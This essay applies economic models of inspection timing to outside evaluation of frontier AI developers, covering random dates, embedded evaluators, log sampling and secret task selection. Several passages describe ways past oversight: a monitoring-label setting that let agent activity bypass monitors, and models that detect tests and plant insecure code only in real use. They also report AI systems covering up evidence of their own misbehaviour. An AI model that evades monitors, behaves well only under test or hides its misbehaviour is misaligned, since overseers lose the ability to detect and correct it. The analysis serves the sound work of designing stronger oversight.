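If the regulator can commit, random inspections are cheaper in this model too. Suppose full effort costs the firm 1 a year and the harshest possible penalty costs it 20. A firm that makes full effort is compliant after a shock 90% of the time, and both sides discount at 10% a year. Achim and Knoepfle's formulas give the following intervals for a firm that reports compliance.

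| Average time between shocks | Fixed inspections without commitment | Random inspections with commitment |
|---|---|---|
| One year | Every 20 months | Every 6.4 years on average |
| One month | Every 3 months | Every 7.9 years on average |

The fixed interval is longest when shocks are moderately frequent. It would be about 18 months with one shock every five years on average, and about 25 months with one every two years. When shocks are very rare, effort seldom makes a difference, so the firm needs the stronger incentive of frequent inspections. Inspections must also be frequent when shocks are very frequent, because a firm that has slipped has a good chance of recovering before a known date. Fixed dates compare worst with random ones when problems disappear quickly, as in the first example. The random intervals are long partly because the penalty is so large. Achim and Knoepfle don't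 claim that a constant rate is the best possible random rule, so the advantage of commitment could be larger.

Self-reporting favours random timing if the evaluator can commit. In Varas and colleagues' model, the regulator needs periodic reviews to keep its information up to date. A regulator that gets honest reports already has that information, so it can choose review dates solely for their effect on incentives. This works only if the firm knows its own state and the regulator can punish false reports.

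An evaluator can inspect at random without committing to do so in advance, but it may then have to accept less than full effort from the developer. *The Tension between Trust and Oversight in Long-term Relationships* (Achim and Knoepfle, 2025) models a principal who repeatedly decides whether to approve resources for an agent and can pay to inspect it. When trust is high, the agent makes some effort but not the maximum, and the principal inspects at random. This resembles the equilibrium of the evaluate-or-not game, where each side's uncertainty about the other kept both randomising.

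Achim and Knoepfle mention two ways to make random inspections credible. One is to separate the decision to inspect from the cost of inspecting. In German banking supervision, either the European Central Bank or the regulator BaFin schedules the audits, and the Bundesbank carries them out. The body that schedules the audits therefore saves nothing by skipping one. The other way is to inspect a fixed share of a large group of firms and publish the results. Everyone can then count the inspections, but no firm can predict its own. Wagner and Knoepfle warn that this is much harder in an industry with a few large companies, such as aircraft manufacturing.

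They also consider a public source of random numbers but find it implausible that a regulator and a firm would go to that much trouble. That seems too pessimistic for a regulator with only a few large firms to watch. A draw using a public lottery number and a published fingerprint takes a few minutes each quarter, and it lets the firm detect a skipped visit almost as reliably as it could under a fixed schedule.

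### Why the models disagree

Each model gives the evaluator a different task, and much of the disagreement comes from there.

| | Can the evaluator commit? | What happens to the evidence of a lapse? | What does a lapsing developer risk? | Does the evaluator value information for its own sake? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varas and colleagues | Yes | It fades as quality changes | Its reputation | In some cases |
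| Ball and Knoepfle | Yes | It stays, except in one extension | The rest of the project | No |
| Lazear | Yes | It exists only during the lapse | A fixed penalty | No |
| Achim and Knoepfle | No, except for comparison | It fades as compliance changes | The largest possible fine | No, because the firm reports honestly |

Introducing fines can have opposite implications for fixed review dates in different models. Varas and colleagues expect limited fines to favour fixed dates. Fines give the firm another reason to make an effort, so the periodic reviews that the regulator wants for information are more likely to be enough. In Achim and Knoepfle's model, fines make honest reporting possible, which removes the need for those reviews. A regulator that introduces fines should therefore consider whether it will also get reliable reports.

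None of the four models lets the evaluator respond to accidents as they happen. *Optimal Monitoring Schedule in Dynamic Contracts* covers that case, with a principal who sees every accident and can also pay the agent. It finds that the best times to monitor depend on when earlier accidents happened, so neither a fixed calendar nor a constant hazard rate is best in general.

Aircraft maintenance shows how hard it can be to tell from practice which assumption matters. The US Federal Aviation Administration requires periodic inspections. Varas and colleagues explain this by the value of finding a fault before it causes a crash. Wagner and Knoepfle suggest that the agency may also need to show that it is still watching. If only incentives to prevent breakdowns mattered, the maintenance argument would favour random dates. One type of check is due every 400 to 600 flight hours, so its timing follows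 wear rather than the calendar. That fits the need for information best, since a part's wear doesn't depend on when the next inspection is due.

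## How well the models fit frontier AI developers

The advice to draw dates at random assumes five things: the developer can change what the evaluator looks at, the evaluator can arrive without warning, one month is much like the next, a bad finding hurts the developer, and the evaluator can't be there all the time. All five are roughly true of inspections at a fish stall, but at a frontier AI developer each holds for only some evaluations.

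### What a developer can change before a visit

In their GovAI paper on embedded assessments, Charnock and colleagues expect unannounced visits to add little when assessors examine something that is hard to manipulate in advance.

Some safeguards take seconds to change. During its three weeks at Anthropic, METR found that the company's monitors covered only agent activity labelled as coming from one program, Claude Code. Changing a single setting removed the label and let the activity bypass the monitors. METR also found a bug that left subagents, which are agents started by other agents, unmonitored. Anthropic fixed the bug in less than 24 hours. There is no sign that Anthropic deliberately exploited either fault. But a developer that wanted to avoid monitoring for a few hours could do so with a setting like this one, then restore the label before the evaluators logged in.

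At the other extreme, a saved copy of a trained model doesn't change. An evaluator that keeps access to an old version can repeat a test months later. Charnock and colleagues called this important for checking results independently in their January paper on model access. But an evaluator can still miss a problem by testing the wrong version. Work by Apollo Research suggests that a model's tendency to pursue hidden goals can grow during training and then become hard to see, so tests of the finished model may not detect it. Randomising the test date wouldn't help with this, but testing saved versions drawn at random from the training run would.

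The table sorts the main objects of an assessment by how easily a developer could prepare them. The speeds are rough guesses.

| What the evaluator examines | How easily the developer can change it | What is worth drawing at random |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring settings and agents' permissions | Within minutes | The date, if evaluators see the settings on arrival |
| Number of reviewers on duty | Within days or weeks | The date |
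| Logs of past agent activity | Hardly at all without leaving gaps | The days to read |
| Saved versions of a model | Not at all, but it can choose which to show | The version to test |

Logs may be less reliable than the table implies. According to an October 2026 entry in METR's *Updates*, AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of their own misbehaviour, so a log can be wrong even if the company is honest.

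Most of the models also assume that the developer knows about its lapse, but Anthropic did not know about the faults METR found there. Deterrence doesn't help with a fault that nobody knows about, and random timing leaves it undetected for longer on average. Suppose a fault is equally likely to appear on any day. If visits take place every six months, it goes undetected for three months on average. If visits are just as frequent on average but occur at random with a constant hazard rate, it goes undetected for six, because a fault is more likely to appear in a long gap than in a short one. An evaluator that is mainly looking for honest mistakes should therefore keep to a fixed schedule.

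### Arriving without warning

Charnock and colleagues argue that unannounced visits make evaluators more likely to see normal conditions, let them check whether the conclusions of an earlier planned review still hold, and give the developer a reason to maintain good practice all year. Of these three effects, most of the timing models calculate only the last, which is deterrence.

The arguments against unannounced visits are mostly practical. The developer has to vet the evaluators, give them managed devices and access to its systems, and find people to supervise them. Staff must make time for interviews at short notice, and the developer might have to pause or modify a large training run. Developers may therefore refuse unannounced visits as long as they have a choice.

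Evaluating a frontier AI model is more like an International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspection than a food inspection, because the evaluator needs the developer to provide access, such as an account and password. A state must approve each IAEA inspector in advance, the inspectors may visit only agreed "strategic points", and the state's representatives can accompany them. Only the date of an unannounced inspection can therefore surprise the state.

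An AI developer could also do the vetting in advance, and Anthropic has already done much of it. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported on 15 October 2026 that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. People with such access could start a spot check on any working day.

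The objection about training runs applies only to some checks. Reading yesterday's logs doesn't interrupt anything, but attacking a live monitor can set off false alarms or disrupt real work. Charnock and colleagues suggest that the developer tag the evaluators' activity so that staff can filter out the alarms. This would reduce the disruption, but the staff who handle alarms would also learn from the tag that a test was under way.

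A thorough review also takes too long to remain a surprise, so the evaluator loses little by scheduling a three-week review in advance. METR and Redwood Research's investigation at OpenAI covered about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries, and the AI-assisted analysis cost roughly $400,000. Unannounced checks are better suited to narrow questions, such as which agents are running without monitoring today.

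### New models and incidents come in bursts

The risk at an AI developer can rise suddenly when the company starts using a new model. METR's four-company exercise, for example, could not cover a stronger model that arrived a month later. If the date of a single visit is drawn at random without regard to such events, the visit can easily be wasted on a month when no new model comes into use.

The evaluator can keep its visits random but make them more likely in some months than in others. Suppose the earlier developer, which loses 6 if a visit finds its lapse, can undo the lapse at once. A lapse earns the developer 3 a month in the two months of the year when it launches a model, and 0.6 a month in the other ten. To deter lapses at all times with a constant hazard rate, the evaluator needs a rate of 1/2 a month, or six visits a year on average. If it uses a rate of 1/2 in the launch months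 and 1/10 in the others, it needs only two visits a year on average.

This works only if the evaluator knows when the risky months are. It can see public launches, but a developer may use a model internally long before releasing it. Event-based reviews therefore rely on the developer to report the agreed triggers, and Charnock and colleagues list several weaknesses in this. Triggers are hard to define precisely, many are visible only inside the company, and the two sides may disagree about whether an event calls for a review. Some triggers, such as a serious incident, occur only after harm has been done. A developer could also split one large change in permissions into several small ones that each stay below the threshold.

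Developers already have a lot of influence over when they are evaluated. METR lists eight reviews and tests of individual developers between March and November 2026, six of which concerned a model about to launch or a risk report the developer had written. Charnock and colleagues write that developers may be more willing to commission a review that no rule requires when they expect it to go well.

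Triggers and lotteries work better together than either does alone. The evaluator could pick a past month at random and compare the developer's records of new models and permission changes with the triggers it reported. Failing to report a trigger would be a lapse that leaves records, so this check doesn't depend on keeping the date secret. The evaluator could also make an evaluation more or less likely depending on what the developer reports. Agarwal and colleagues point to older economic models of auditing in which random audits that depend on the report are optimal.

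*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) recommends the same combination of triggered and random audits for AI agents that might collude. Triggered audits start when a monitor's reading crosses a threshold, and random ones make it harder for agents to behave well only when they expect scrutiny.

Until continuous evaluation is possible, Charnock and colleagues recommend periodic reviews, with extra ones after major events and no randomised timing. This approach is sensible for finding unknown faults, but it is a weaker defence against a developer willing to prepare for a scheduled review.

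### What a bad finding costs the developer

In the models, a developer that gets caught is penalised or at least has to stop. How much it loses in practice depends on whether the evaluation is voluntary, contractual or required by law.

In a purely voluntary evaluation, the developer chooses the evaluator and the scope, and may control what the public learns. According to METR (2026), Anthropic received a 26-page report on the March exercise, while only some METR staff received a redacted version. METR published more detailed findings in May. In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI could redact any non-public information beyond an agreed description of the scope and terms. Charnock and colleagues also discuss exit clauses, which would let a developer block the findings altogether.

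Such rights can easily undo deterrence. In the game of evaluating or not, the developer gained 2 from an undetected lapse and lost 8 if caught, so evaluations could deter it if they found more than 20% of lapses. Suppose the developer can suppress three out of four bad findings and loses nothing from a suppressed finding. Its average loss when a lapse is found falls from 8 to 2, and evaluations then have to find more than half of all lapses to deter it.

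In the models, the developer also can't refuse to take part. Charnock and colleagues point out that a company that voluntarily hosts evaluators takes on legal and reputational risks that a competitor can avoid by refusing them access. An evaluator that insists on surprise visits and full publication may get no invitations. But a developer also has its own reasons to want some faults found. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI temporarily slowed its model development and reported great cost and delay to its research.

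A contract can settle the consequences before anyone knows the findings. Under the October arrangement, Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and the company's practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question in public. Customer data, legally privileged information and the model's architecture remain off limits. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker rights for now. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest of three tiers, where evaluators investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish.

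Publication doesn't oblige the developer to fix anything, so Charnock and colleagues want a named senior employee to be accountable for the company's response, and serious or unresolved concerns to go to the board. METR's public report on its March exercise doesn't describe such a procedure.

Only a law can stop developers from declining, as the Illinois audit duty will from 2028. Until then, the penalty *F* in the models mostly represents embarrassment, lost trust and any penalties set by the contract. *F* probably varies a lot between companies, so any exact evaluation frequency calculated from it is unreliable.

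### Evaluators who stay

The timing of evaluations matters because they are scarce, and the continuous presence that Charnock and colleagues prefer would end that scarcity. Some industries already have such a presence. American slaughterhouses can't process animals for human food unless a federal inspector is present, every US nuclear plant has at least two resident inspectors, and bank examiners work permanently inside the largest American banks.

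With resident evaluators, a developer has no time between visits when it can feel safe. Resident evaluators also learn how the company's systems work, don't have to negotiate access each time, and can check whether a fix still works months later. This last advantage is considerable because the labelling fault at Anthropic was, according to METR, "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of the infrastructure.

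The main drawback of stationing evaluators at developers is that few organisations can do this work, and anyone stationed at one developer is unavailable to the others. Evaluators who work alongside the same people for years may also become reluctant to criticise them. Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating staff, or having the evaluators' colleagues outside the company review the findings. Rotation loses some of the knowledge that makes residence worthwhile, so outside review seems the better first step.

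Six residents still can't examine everything, but they can choose at random which system to test this week, which training environments to inspect, or which day's logs to read. Choosing randomly among past logs has an advantage over choosing among future dates, because the evaluator can make the choice after the developer has acted, when a leak would come too late to be useful.

The sample has to be fairly large if lapses are rare. Suppose a developer switched off its monitoring on 10 of the year's 250 working days. Evaluators who read the logs of five random days have about a 19% chance of including at least one of the ten, and those who read 50 days have a 90% chance. AI graders could screen all the logs while people read a sample, although METR and Redwood found such tools often unreliable at OpenAI.

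The developer must also be unable to rewrite the logs after the draw. It could give the evaluators a cryptographic fingerprint of each day's logs that night. This would expose later changes to the logs, but not activity the developer never logged.

### What the evaluator is paid for

An evaluator may not want to be thorough. *Both eyes open* (Bova, 2024) models a market in which auditors choose whether to pay for good methods. AI companies see this choice before they decide whether to work safely, and the government can't observe an auditor's quality directly.

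In the main example, good methods cost an auditor 1 more than it earns from them. They detect 60% of unsafe behaviour, while a poor auditor detects none. The government has 1.2 to offer per company and can spend it in two ways:

| | Good auditor, so companies behave safely | Poor auditor, so companies behave unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| A bounty of 1.2 for each unsafe company caught | −1 | 0 |
| A payment of 1.2, withdrawn if the auditor misses unsafe behaviour | 0.2 | 0 |

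A good auditor deters every company from being unsafe, so under the bounty it catches nobody and loses money. Auditors then stop investing, and companies become unsafe again. The regular payment instead rewards auditors for deterrence. In simulations with 50 auditors and 50 companies that imitate their more successful peers, the bounty had almost no effect, while the regular payment led many auditors, though not all, to invest when the risks were high enough to justify it.

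The payment scheme is demanding because the government needs another way, such as incident monitoring, to find out what an auditor missed. The benefit was also weaker with about 10 AI companies than with 50, and few companies are at the frontier.

Later work suggests that the bounty fails largely because companies can see how good their auditor is. In the data-deletion game of Lin and colleagues, the auditor receives fines as its bounty but keeps testing, because the company can't see how many tests it runs and so never fully adapts to that number. Agarwal and colleagues cite Bova's finding that auditors lose their incentive to stay vigilant, and the changing rewards in their own model are one possible solution.

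Frontier developers are closer to the companies in Bova's model, because they choose their evaluators and can watch them work, but their payment arrangements follow neither of Bova's schemes. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture directly for embedded evaluations, and the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the developers they assess. An evaluator that missed a lapse would lose some reputation if the lapse later led to an incident. This loss resembles Bova's withdrawn payment, but an evaluator that depends on the developer for other work also has a reason not to find too many lapses.

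### Drawing tasks instead of dates

An evaluator can also randomise the content of a test. *Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies an evaluator that wants models to do well on every task society needs done but doesn't know what all those tasks are. The developer may know tasks that the evaluator doesn't, and trains its model to get the best score.

If the evaluator publishes a fixed list with gaps, the developer gains nothing by training for the missing tasks. Truong and colleagues prove that no scoring rule based on such a list can guarantee the best model for society. If the evaluator instead draws one task in secret, the developer does best by training for every task it thinks might be drawn. This can include tasks the evaluator doesn't know about, as long as the developer thinks the evaluator might know about them.

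The result for society then falls short of the best possible by at most

4 × *B* × *D*,

where *B* is the largest difference in score that any task can show between two models. *D* measures how far the developer's beliefs about the test are from what society needs. It is 0 if they match exactly and 1 if they have nothing in common. Since the shortfall can never exceed *B* anyway, the bound guarantees something only if *D* is below 1/4, so it requires a rather well-informed developer.

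Repeated tests gradually reveal the evaluator's selection. If the developer starts with perfect beliefs and has seen *m* of *N* tasks, the bound becomes 4*B* × *m*/(*m* + *N*). With 400 tasks and four revealed per round, the bound is 0.36*B* after ten rounds and guarantees nothing after 34. If the evaluator reveals fewer tasks per round, the developer learns the selection more slowly, but the scores are noisier. The evaluator can recover by using incident reports and audits to find and fill gaps in its selection.

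Truong and colleagues tested this in a simulation based on 48 AI models' answers to questions in MMLU-Pro, a public benchmark. The evaluator knew only four of eight underlying skills. When it published its tasks, the simulated developer's model stayed well below the best possible, however many tasks there were. When it kept them secret, a developer that knew all eight skills and had enough examples produced a model close to the best possible. The simulated developer was designed only to maximise its score, so real companies may respond less strongly.

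The evaluator loses nothing by announcing the date of such a test, as long as the tasks stay secret. An evaluator can use random tasks to influence which abilities a developer builds into its model, and random dates to influence how the developer behaves between visits.

### Models that recognise a test

A surprise visit catches the company unprepared but may not surprise its model. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) analyses a game in which the model is the evaluator's opponent. A company tests a coding assistant 1,000 times and then uses it 10,000 times, but only if it wrote no deliberately insecure code in the tests. A *misaligned* model, one whose goals conflict with the company's, wants to plant insecure code in real use.

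If the model planted such code in a fixed 1% of tasks, it would have less than one chance in 20,000 of passing. A strategic model that can't tell tests from real use, and gains nothing from tasks it does properly, would do best to plant it in about one task in 1,000. It would then have a 37% chance of passing all the tests and would plant insecure code about ten times in real use. If it recognises every test, it can pass them all and then plant insecure code at any rate in real use.

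More tests don't always help when the model recognises only some situations. If it often sees a clear sign of real use that a tester could hardly fake, its best plan may be to behave well until that sign appears. It would then pass 10,000 tests as easily as 1,000. Kovařík and colleagues present these games as simple illustrations, and none of their numbers is an estimate of how a real model would behave.

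However, some real models recognise tests. Charnock and colleagues cite a study in which OpenAI's o3 went from saying it might be under evaluation in 2% of cases to saying so in over 20% during one phase of training. They also describe an Anthropic model that seemed acceptable in the company's automated alignment tests but was very willing to join a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack.

Changing the date of an evaluation does not stop a model from recognising the test and reacting to it, because the model responds to its inputs. A company can also build in this recognition deliberately. Volkswagen, for example, sold diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests and temporarily reduced emissions. Inspectors who arrived unannounced and ran the standard test would still have found nothing wrong.

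Evaluators inside a company can avoid part of the problem by reading randomly chosen logs of the model's ordinary work, which is much harder for the model to recognise as a test than an artificial task. But if a model behaves well until it is sure it is in real use, evaluators will find the misbehaviour in the logs only after it has begun.
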